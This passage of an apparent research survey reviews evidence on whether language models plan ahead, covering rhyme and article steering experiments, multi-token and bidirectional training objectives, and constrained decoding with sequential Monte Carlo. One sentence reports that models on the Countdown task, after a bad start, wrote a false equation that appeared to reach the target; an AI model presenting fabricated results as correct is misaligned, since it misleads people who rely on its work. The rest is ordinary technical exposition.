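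In the 14B model, features for accountants were active before the article, and these fed into features that promote "an". Where a model had correctly produced "an", Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had failed to produce it, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability rose sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Neither intervention had much effect where the correct article was "a", which a model can produce by following the usual pattern.

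The result has two less interesting possible explanations. The accountant feature might happen to raise the probability of "an" directly. But boosting it while holding all the other features fixed had a much weaker effect, and hurt as often as it helped, so most of its influence must pass through other features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That is less plausible for "is 1 dog", which involves a similar mechanism.

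The ability did not extend to a similar task in Spanish, where the article has to match the gender of the coming noun. No Qwen-3 model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few features for the planned noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning one kind of task at a time, depending on how common the task is and how much planning reduces the training loss.

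### Rhymes in open models

A rhyme gives a model more room to plan than an article does, because the model can prepare for it over a whole line instead of a single word. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line end became active and directed the model's attention to the end of the first line, which provided the sound to match.

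They next intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and injecting those for another. The 14B model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning by their definition. The middle of the second line also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these changes helped lead up to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then had the model supply it while they steered toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the changed words were no better than the originals at preparing for it.

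There were exceptions in some lines that ended in short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before "in the". Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer ordinary prose. In one story, Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it". When they raised the "night" feature, she saw a cat "in the night". Steering toward "dream" could produce a "recurring dream". They counted an output as a success if it contained the target word, stayed coherent and had adapted its wording to fit. Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only 10% of outputs.

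In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1B to 32B parameters, including Qwen-3 models. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they used 85 first lines to calculate steering directions and another 20 for testing. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, in most cases about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. Given a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

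To test for backward planning, they delete the first line of a couplet, so that nothing indicates a rhyme, and the last word of the second line. They then ask the model to finish what remains, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". If the line was written to lead up to that rhyme, the model should choose "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own.

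One weakness is that the subject of a poem can also favour a rhyme. A first line that ends in "night" tends to be about darkness, and a second line about darkness is more likely to end in "light", whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering partly addresses this problem because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line the same. But a direction averaged from lines ending in "pain" and "rain" may still encode a gloomy mood as well as the sound.

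Maar and colleagues also gave the models a version of the "an accountant" test. They asked questions whose answer was one of a pair, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the models' activations at the question mark toward the other answer. All 23 models passed, with the article changing along with the noun.

To find where in the text models represent the rhyme, Ma and Rui patched activations at the last word of the first line and at the line break in 14 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. Patching the last word redirected the rhyme in nearly all models above about 3B parameters. Patching the line break redirected it only in Gemma-3-27B, where the second line used the substituted rhyme up to 63% of the time.

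In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network's 62 layers. Patching the last word works only before that point, and patching the line break works only after it. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Patching these five heads along the path from the last word to the line break recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

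Probes had also found the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but patching it there had almost no effect. This confirms Hanna and Ameisen's objection in a second task. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%), but a steering experiment with far more data showed the same contrast between the models.

### Is remembering a rhyme a plan?

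The three studies of open models seem to disagree. One found planning in every model, another found it only in larger models, and the third found it at the line break in a single model.

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models given couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 23 models, 1B to 32B | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B |
| How they changed the rhyme | Suppressing and injecting features | Steering | Activation patching, checked by steering |
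| Effect at the end of the first line | New rhyme in larger models, about 40% of the time | New rhyme in all models | New rhyme in most models above about 3B |
| Effect at the line break | Not tested separately | Marked only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Do the middle words prepare for the rhyme? | Little sign of it | Yes, to some degree in every model | Not tested |

The three studies disagree less than they first appear to. All found that information at the end of the first line determines the rhyme in the larger models. Maar and colleagues' line-break results are also consistent with those of Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2 9B, the other model where the line break mattered.

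The only real factual conflict is about the middle of the line, where the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model toward the new rhyme when they asked it for the last word. The steering already supplied the sound, so a slight hint in the preceding words could easily have made no difference. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, which makes a slight hint detectable. The middle words could well contain some trace of the coming rhyme that does little to help the model reach it, which would fit both results. The interventions also differed in strength. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the old rhyme may have kept influencing the line. Running both tests on the same lines from the same models would settle most of the disagreement.

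The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Suppose a poet writes the second line without planning its rhyme, and only at the last word looks back at "fright" and chooses "night". If someone had secretly changed "fright" to "fear", the poet would have ended the line with "near" instead. Patching the last word of the first line is much like changing the word on the page. It would change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned ahead, so a successful patch shows only that the model uses the word it has to rhyme with.

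A plan represents later content, whereas "fright" and its sound are earlier content. Remembering the sound constrains a future word but does not select one. The constraint becomes part of a plan when it leads the model to favour particular words before reaching the end, and these words affect what it writes on the way. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test is evidence of this effect on the intervening text, and it matters more to the case for planning than the success of steering does.

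By the same standard, the rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B is only a reminder, since five attention heads copy it there from the previous word. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses it during normal writing or is affected only when researchers insert a different rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model represented "rabbit", a particular word that had not yet appeared and that helped produce the comparison leading up to it. The accountant example also shows a plan in this sense, though only for the next word or two.

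### Words held silently

Newer work has found planned words in a larger model by a different route. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations h at one token would affect the model's final activations at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

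J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues use this to calculate a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. At any point in a text, the strongest directions give a short list of words that the model is disposed to output at some stage. They compare this list to a mental workspace.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending, which still rhymed, unlike the injected "green". This is a clear example of both forward and backward planning, but it is only one couplet, and they report only one word of preparation for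 the rhyme.

The same study found that much writing does not depend on such words. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace by removing the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. On ordinary documents, most of the model's next-token predictions changed little, and its prose stayed fluent. The model did much worse on tasks that depend on an unspoken intermediate step. On questions that require two facts in succession, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, its accuracy fell close to zero under the most extensive removal.

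Writing sonnets was among the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 did worse with its workspace suppressed. Its sonnets were well below the standard of those by Haiku 4.5, a smaller model left intact. This is consistent with the couplet experiments, since a sonnet has fourteen line endings to arrange. But a sonnet also has a metre and an argument, and it is unclear from the score which of these failed.

Stories were affected much less, and their graded quality fell only slightly. Perhaps writing a short story requires little use of the workspace. But for this test Gurnee and colleagues removed the workspace from only the first third of the layers where it operates, so later layers could have restored some of it. The quality grades may also depend more on good prose than on a well-prepared ending. The researchers did not check whether details from the beginning still mattered at the end, which is how the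 two detective stories in section one differed.

The removal harmed the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace steps the model would otherwise have to hold internally. An outline could similarly reduce what a model has to hold internally while writing a story.

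### From a planned word to a planned plot

In the experiments so far, the plan is a single word, and the form of the text fixes where it goes. In a couplet, the rhyme is due in about eight tokens, and only a few dozen words would fit. The model prepares for the rhyme with an article, a comparison or a phrase such as "in the". The form of a mystery does not fix which sentence exposes the widow, and hundreds of different sentences could express her guilt. A plan to make her guilty would have to affect the coat on page one, the ferry on page three and the detective's questions in between, and persist for thousands of tokens.

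The tools are also better suited to words than to events. The Jacobian lens in its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes plot events such as "the widow did it". Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing the causes of larger actions, such as a model's decision to make a certain suggestion, but say that little work has done this. Pochinkov and colleagues came closest to searching for a plot when they tried to decode outlines. They recovered subjects much better than details and did not test whether the model used either.

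A writer with a planned plot also has to work around obstacles, and models do this only crudely with planned words. Hanna and Ameisen forced models to continue after the wrong article. The best models still wrote the intended word up to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant". In the counting task, the larger models tended instead to keep the sentence grammatical but give the wrong answer. When forced to continue after "is", they often wrote "1" whatever the correct number was. A writer who adapts could have avoided both errors, for example by writing "a qualified accountant". Hanna and Ameisen checked only whether the intended word came next, so they would have missed such solutions.

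For Mrs Vane, the decisive experiment would be to replace any representation of her guilt with one of her partner's guilt just before the model describes her coat, and see whether the model now describes it as wet. None of these studies attempted anything like it. Most of the models they examined are small by current standards. Since Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, both found stronger signs of planning in larger models, today's models may plan further ahead than "in the night". But size alone does not guarantee it. The 70B Llama model, the largest that Ma and Rui tested, showed no causal use of the line break.

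Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to learn backward planning. A model that fails to predict "an" is penalized for that one token, but the training text then supplies the "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. The model never has to finish a sentence that contains its own bad choice. A model trained on its own writing, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, does have to continue from its mistakes. Other researchers have kept prediction as the training task but changed what the model must predict, so that the penalty at each token depends on more than the next token.

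## Training objectives that look past the next token

Teacher forcing means training a model to predict each token from the true tokens before it. This makes training efficient because the model can process every position in a text at once instead of waiting for its own output, but it may also make planning hard to learn.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that on some tasks teacher forcing prevents a model from learning to predict the next token accurately at all. These are tasks in which the writer must work out a later token before an earlier one. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this problem more serious than the accumulation of mistakes, a common criticism of next-token models. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But such a model has learned the task, they argue,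 and another program could catch its mistakes and make it try again.

### A shortcut on a star-shaped graph

Their example is finding a route through a star-shaped network, whose arms meet only at the centre. Suppose the two arms are 4 → 9 → 2 → 7 and 4 → 1 → 8 → 5. The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 5. The correct answer is 4, 1, 8, 5. A solver working forward from 4 would have to follow the arms to see which one reaches 5. Working backward from 5 is easy, because only one link leads to each number along the way.

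Under teacher forcing, however, the model sees the true route so far at each step:

| True route so far | Next number | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Tracing the route back from 5 |
| 4, 1 | 8 | Finding the link that starts at 1 |
| 4, 1, 8 | 5 | Finding the link that starts at 8 |

The last two predictions need only a simple lookup that ignores the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first step. The penalty for getting that step wrong gives little guidance, because one wrong lookup on the way back from the goal usually produces a wrong answer, just as several would. If each of l lookups could be any of C operations, training might have to search Cˡ combinations, which is 100,000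 for ten operations and five lookups.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles until the models fitted the training examples perfectly, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, so the models were in effect picking an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the route in reverse, from the goal to the start, did far better.

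Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. If a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, a model can learn to predict the resolution by simple deduction from the earlier parts. It may then never learn how the author planned those parts, and may write arbitrary conflicts with contrived resolutions. In the story of Mrs Vane, the dry coat corresponds to the first step and the accusation to the easy steps that follow.

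They did not test this conjecture, and the analogy between the puzzle and storytelling is loose. The puzzle has only one correct first step, and a wrong one makes it impossible to solve. A storyteller with no fixed ending can make the coat wet or dry and still find a good solution later. The analogy is closer when the ending is fixed in advance.

### What a model can represent and what it learns

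The chain rule of probability, the factorisation in section one, allows a next-token model to represent any distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but argue that training may not find the right probabilities. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, likewise note that standard language models can represent solutions to the star puzzle. But they prove that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct route is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones), which the usual training algorithms are notoriously bad at.

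Even so, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Looking beyond the next token* that a pretrained 3B Llama model learned the puzzle from next-token training alone when it had two or five short arms. With twenty arms, or two longer ones, the model did no better than chance.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) provides more striking counter-evidence. In its version of the puzzle, the model first memorises the links of one large graph, so the prompt no longer needs to list them. Next-token models then find the route, even when trained only on the first step. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, they predicted the first step of unseen routes with up to 100% accuracy. Learning the hard token in isolation is therefore sometimes tractable. Whether facts are memorised or given in the prompt may matter for stories, since a model can memorise that rain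 wets coats but can find the facts of a new mystery only in its text.

Writing before answering also changes the task. If a model first writes 5, 8, 1, 4, each number after the first requires only one lookup, and the model can then copy the list in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is compatible with the success of chains of thought, because their puzzle provides no such steps before the answer. Similarly, notes naming the widow as the murderer would make the dry coat much easier to predict. Published novels rarely include such notes, so a model has to learn to write them another way, such as through rewards.

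### Predicting several tokens at once

The simplest change to the training objective is multi-token prediction. In Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), the model predicts the next n tokens from each position:

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for the token i places ahead, and n = 1 gives the ordinary loss. A separate output component, or head, makes each prediction, but all the heads use the same main network. That network therefore has to compute information that will be useful several tokens later. The model can still write one token at a time, using only the first head.

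At the start of the star puzzle, a model that predicts two tokens must predict 8 without seeing 1, so the simple lookup no longer works. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on two-armed stars with five nodes per route. With 500,000 examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

They also proved how this happens in a simplified two-layer network, on routes of three nodes. The extra token to predict is the goal, which is already in the prompt, so the second head trains the first layer to attend to it. The second layer can then find the node that links to the goal. The network learns this backward planning from a change to the loss alone.

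Removing the shortcut accounts for only part of the benefit of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also tested models on a tree that branches at every step, so that the previous node does not reveal the next one. Next-token models began to learn this task, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every condition must hold at once, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

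Multi-token prediction also improves code generation, but mainly in larger models. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the method made the smallest ones worse. The 13B model solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model.

The results for ordinary language were weaker. At 7B parameters, predicting two tokens made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four lowered the scores. Summaries improved slightly, but the advantage shrank with more training data. In mathematics, the two-token model outperformed the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but fell behind it after 500 billion.

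Developers have adopted multi-token prediction for large models such as DeepSeek-V3. According to *AdaMTP* (2026), they do so partly to improve long-range planning, while others add extra prediction heads to already trained models to make them generate text faster. These added heads use the information about later tokens that *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports in ordinary next-token models.

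### Predicting from both ends

The Belief State Transformer reads a text from both ends. One network, F, encodes the beginning up to token t, and another, B, encodes the ending from token s onward. From the two encodings, the model predicts the token just after the beginning and the token just before the ending:

L = −log p_next(xₜ₊₁ | F, B) − log p_prev(xₛ₋₁ | F, B)

Training averages this loss over many choices of t and s. In the dry-coat story, the beginning might stop at "hung her black coat over my chair, where it left", and the ending might start with "Your coat was dry". The model must then predict "no", the word that follows the beginning, given an ending that contains the solution. To generate text without a specified ending, the model uses an empty one.

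The Belief State Transformer is named after a belief state, a summary of the text so far that contains everything needed to predict the rest. Hu and colleagues prove that an ideal Belief State Transformer forms one, while even a perfect next-token predictor does not necessarily do so. A belief state is not yet a plan, however, because it can cover many possible endings without specifying which one to write.

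The model solved all three star graphs in Hu and colleagues' tests, including one with two arms of 20 nodes, while multi-token prediction solved only the smallest. The model's original version trained about fifteen times more slowly than a standard model, and a later version trained about four times more slowly.

Several of the same researchers then developed a cheaper method, described in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A small auxiliary network predicts the model's activations at the next token from its current activations and that token. Training adds a penalty for the errors:

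L = L_next-token + λ₁ × (error in predicted activations) + λ₂ × (error in the token probabilities they imply)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each penalty. Since the next activations help predict the ones after them, information about later text can spread back to earlier tokens. The method solved nearly all the star puzzles tested, including a graph with seven arms of seven nodes on which the Belief State Transformer began to fail.

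On Countdown, it raised accuracy from 33% with next-token training to 55% when predicting one step ahead, and 59% with eight. Most arithmetic errors came in the last equation. After a bad start, a model could no longer reach the target, so it wrote a false equation that appeared to. This resembles the contrived resolution that Bachmann and Nagarajan expected in stories, but it is easier to detect.

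The gains nearly disappeared in general language tests. For 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 59.2%.

### Predicting a summary of later text

Multi-token prediction becomes impractical if the important information is hundreds of tokens away, because each extra token needs its own head. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead train a single extra head to predict a summary of the later text. Their simplest summary lists which tokens will occur in a coming stretch of text, ignoring order. A model trained this way solved star puzzles that multi-token prediction could not, though the puzzles had longer routes and there were fewer training examples than in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

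A list of coming tokens includes many that have nothing to do with the present one. Mahajan and colleagues therefore train a second language model on text in reverse order, and use its activations R as the summary. The main model's extra head, A, learns to match them:

L = L_next-token + Σₜ ‖A(x₁, …, xₜ) − R(xₜ₊₂, …, x_T)‖²

The reverse model predicts each token from the text that follows it, so it should keep the later details that matter for that token. When it predicts the mention of the dry coat, for instance, it would already have processed the detective's accusation.

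Mahajan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens with each objective. The multi-token model in the table predicts one extra token. The mathematics and code scores are the percentages of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (general reasoning) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (general reasoning) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
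| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The gains over next-token training are clearest in code and general reasoning. The gain on MATH is within the margin of error, the summary model did slightly worse on GSM8K, and results at 3B parameters were mixed. Training the reverse model roughly doubles the total computation, but the comparison controlled only for data, so a next-token model with twice the computation might have closed some of the gap.

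### Evidence from stories

Far less of the evidence comes from prose. Hu and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter Belief State Transformer on stories of up to 256 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. They then gave it the beginning and end of each of 100 unseen stories and asked it to write the middle. In 64% of cases (95% interval 54% to 74%), GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its version to that of a similar-sized next-token model trained to fill gaps.

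Some of the Belief State Transformer's advantage may not come from planning. The competing model often failed to join its text grammatically to the given ending, which would count against it even if it had planned the events well. The two models also used different search methods to choose among drafts, and the Belief State Transformer did worse when it used the other model's method.

Thankaraj and colleagues changed the training data but kept the next-token loss. They copied a later sentence into an earlier point in a story, between special markers, with a note of how many sentences ahead it belonged. This lets a user specify a future sentence as a goal. When given such a goal, the trained model wrote stories that GPT-4 preferred 76.5% of the time over those of an ordinary next-token model prompted with examples.

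Without a supplied goal, the judge preferred the new model's stories only 40% of the time (interval 36% to 45%), so the training seems to have made free storytelling worse. Thankaraj and colleagues say the judge's preferences appeared to depend on the endings rather than on coherence or creativity. But better planning ought to improve endings. The model had learned to use a supplied goal, which is different from choosing a good one.

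Other work tests storytelling less directly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also used TinyStories, but only to show that probes could predict tokens up to 20 places ahead better when models were trained with its objective than with others. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that, on abstract puzzles meant to stand in for creative work, multi-token methods produced more diverse and original output than next-token training.

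None of these studies tests whether the new objectives help a model prepare an ending over thousands of words. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's fiction with that of other models cannot settle this, because the models differ in much more than their training loss. A better test would use Mahajan and colleagues' 8B models, which share training data. Researchers could have them write long mysteries with assigned culprits, then change the culprit and check whether the early clues change too.

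For now, giving the model a goal improves prose the most. Other methods can do this without retraining the model, by changing how it chooses each word.

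## Steering word choice towards a constraint

The program that draws each token can change the language model's probabilities before the draw, which can steer a trained model toward a chosen property without retraining. It is hard to know which words to favour early in a text to bring about something at its end.

### Reweighting the next word

Let a be the wanted property, such as "the finished story convicts Mrs Vane". The program should draw each token from the model's probabilities given both the text so far and a. By Bayes' rule, these are

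p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) / p(a | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xₜ)

The model already provides p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The other factor is the probability that the finished text will have the property if the model continues from xₜ as usual.

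Suppose the story has reached "Her coat was" and only three words can follow. The figures are invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance that the story then convicts her | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| heavy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| dry | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.30, the chance of a conviction before the word is chosen. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the last column. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) keeps this denominator in the formula, which shows how much each word changes the chance of reaching the goal. "Dry" triples the chance of a conviction, from 0.30 to 0.90, so its probability also triples. "Wet" is still the most likely word, because the widow is convicted in some stories where her coat is wet.

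If it chose every token with the right probabilities, the program would produce the same distribution of stories as one that wrote ordinary stories and discarded all those in which she is let off. But discarding can take many attempts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the expected number is one divided by the share of stories that qualify. That is about three here, but it would be a million if she were convicted in only one story in a million.

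### From control codes to predictors

One early approach, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model to compute the left-hand side of the formula directly. Each training text began with a control code, which usually named the text's source. Given the code for horror and the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a handle coming through a hole and a scream. With the code for product reviews, it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well". Further codes could set a review's star rating. But the developers had to choose the codes before training, and most codes specify a kind of text rather than an outcome.

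In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 without retraining it, by adjusting its activations as it generated text. Before each token, the program calculates which small change to the activations would most increase a score for the desired attribute, and makes a few such changes. For a topic, the score is the probability that the next token comes from a list of relevant words. Human judges rated 46.9% of the steered passages as on topic, compared with 11.1% of the unsteered ones.

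This method soon produces unnatural text if nothing limits it, so Dathathri and colleagues penalised departures from the model's original predictions and blended the new probabilities with the old ones. Average fluency still fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5 when they steered for positive or negative sentiment. Generating several passages and keeping the best raised it to 3.29.

Their method accounts only for the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead trained a predictor to estimate from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have the property. Each training text provides many examples, because every beginning of it gets the same label as the whole. During generation, the program multiplies GPT-2's probabilities by the predictor's, as the formula requires.

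Yang and Klein tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, the program had to write a second in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. It succeeded 44% of the time, while unsteered GPT-2 and Dathathri and colleagues' method never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. But the program's lines were less natural than unsteered ones. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, was 70.9, compared with 44.3.

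After a line ending in "I fear", the program wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." It could have used "clear" two syllables earlier, but "pretty" delays the word until the tenth syllable, where the rhyme is due. Yang and Klein describe this as planning for the future. The method prepares for the rhyme, but its predictor estimates only the chance that some suitable rhyme will follow. The method doesn't need to represent "clear" before the word appears, so this is weaker evidence of a plan than the representation of "rabbit" found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

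### Attributes and endings

Steering a text towards a tone or topic takes little foresight, because both show from the start. A hostile review usually sounds hostile in its first sentence, and whatever makes that sentence hostile helps to make the whole review hostile. But Mrs Vane's conviction is settled only at the end, so to judge how the word "dry" on page one affects it, a program must estimate what the model would write over thousands of tokens.

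Loula and colleagues call the ideal estimate the expected future potential, an average over every possible continuation. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible. A program could approximate it with rollouts, finishing the story many times from each candidate word and counting the convictions, but this means writing hundreds of stories to choose a single word.

Suppose a lightweight predictor can't yet predict how the story will end, so it gives each of the three words a 0.30 chance of leading to a conviction. The formula then returns the model's original probabilities, and the model probably describes the coat as wet. The same happens for pages, until the detective says "It was" and the predictor rules out every continuation except "Mrs Vane". The story meets the constraint, but the accusation contradicts everything before it. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential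 Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that fill in a whole text over several rounds. If only the finished text receives a score, nothing guides the intermediate rounds.

The opposite error, favouring the goal too strongly at every word, also makes the prose worse. When Yang and Klein added a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list, the program often just repeated the listed words. Human judges rated the fluency of its text 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for text steered by the predictor.

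In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. The simplest method, masking, gives zero probability to any token that would immediately break the rule. One continuation got as far as "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but by then the model could no longer finish the word.

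### Writing several drafts at once

Lew and colleagues' solution, sequential Monte Carlo steering, keeps several drafts going and repeatedly moves effort to the more promising ones. It repeats three steps, usually after every token:

1. Propose. The program extends each draft with a token drawn from the model, or from a masked version of it.
2. Weight. It multiplies the draft's weight by

   [p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] × [ψ(x₁, …, xₜ) / ψ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

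Here q is the probability with which the program drew the token, and ψ is its estimate of the chance that the finished text will have the property. At the end, a check of the finished text replaces the estimate. In the third step, the program resamples by drawing a new set from the old drafts in proportion to their weights. This copies some drafts, drops others, and makes the weights equal again.

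Suppose ten drafts have reached "Her coat was", and the unmasked model continues six with "wet", three with "heavy" and one with "dry". Since q equals p, the weights depend only on the estimates. From the figures in the table, each "wet" draft gets a weight of 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, each "heavy" draft gets 1, and the "dry" draft gets 3. Resampling then produces, on average, four "wet" drafts, three "heavy" and three "dry", which matches the steered probabilities. The copies of the "dry" draft can then become different stories.

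The ratio p/q corrects for masking. If the mask permits only tokens that together had 2% of the model's probability, it makes each of them 50 times likelier, and the ratio cuts the draft's weight to a fiftieth of its previous value. A draft stuck at "mortg" would therefore probably disappear. With this method, Lew and colleagues' model produced the statement that the Fed "will buy $100B in debt per month", which satisfies the rule and reads naturally.

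The method can recover from a bad choice without foreseeing the trouble it causes, as long as that trouble appears while better drafts survive. If a bad choice in the first chapter of a mystery causes trouble only on the last page, repeated copying may have left ten drafts that all share that chapter.

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts on tasks where unfinished text can be usefully checked. For example, a computer can run a half-written program to see whether it crashes, but there is no comparable check for a half-written mystery story. Accuracy rose from 21% to 41% on Python programming for data science, and from 53% to 62% on database queries.

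*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to conversation. It steers a chatbot toward grammar that a learner of English needs to practise, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A short program favours drafts in which "enjoy" has appeared, and another parses the finished reply to check the construction. Using eight drafts instead of one raised the success rate of a small model (0.5 billion parameters) from 58% to 98%.

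They also compared the method with Yang and Klein's predictor-based method on replies that had to include up to six constructions. With 32 drafts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model included 78% of them on average, compared with 69% for Yang and Klein's method. Its ratings for appropriateness and relevance were only slightly lower than with one draft. But on a test of over 1,200 constructions, GPT-5.4 did better than the steered Llama model when simply asked to use them, succeeding 96% of the time at the most advanced level, compared with 75%. A strong model may therefore need only an instruction when the constraint can be stated in a sentence.

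### Steering toward an end state

Some methods learn to estimate how the text will turn out. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do this for properties that can only be judged once the text is finished. In one task, a small story model had to write 15 tokens linking the opening "Once upon a time, there was a" to ten given tokens. They generated whole stories and treated the last ten tokens of each as the goal, so the tokens before them were a perfect example of how to reach it.

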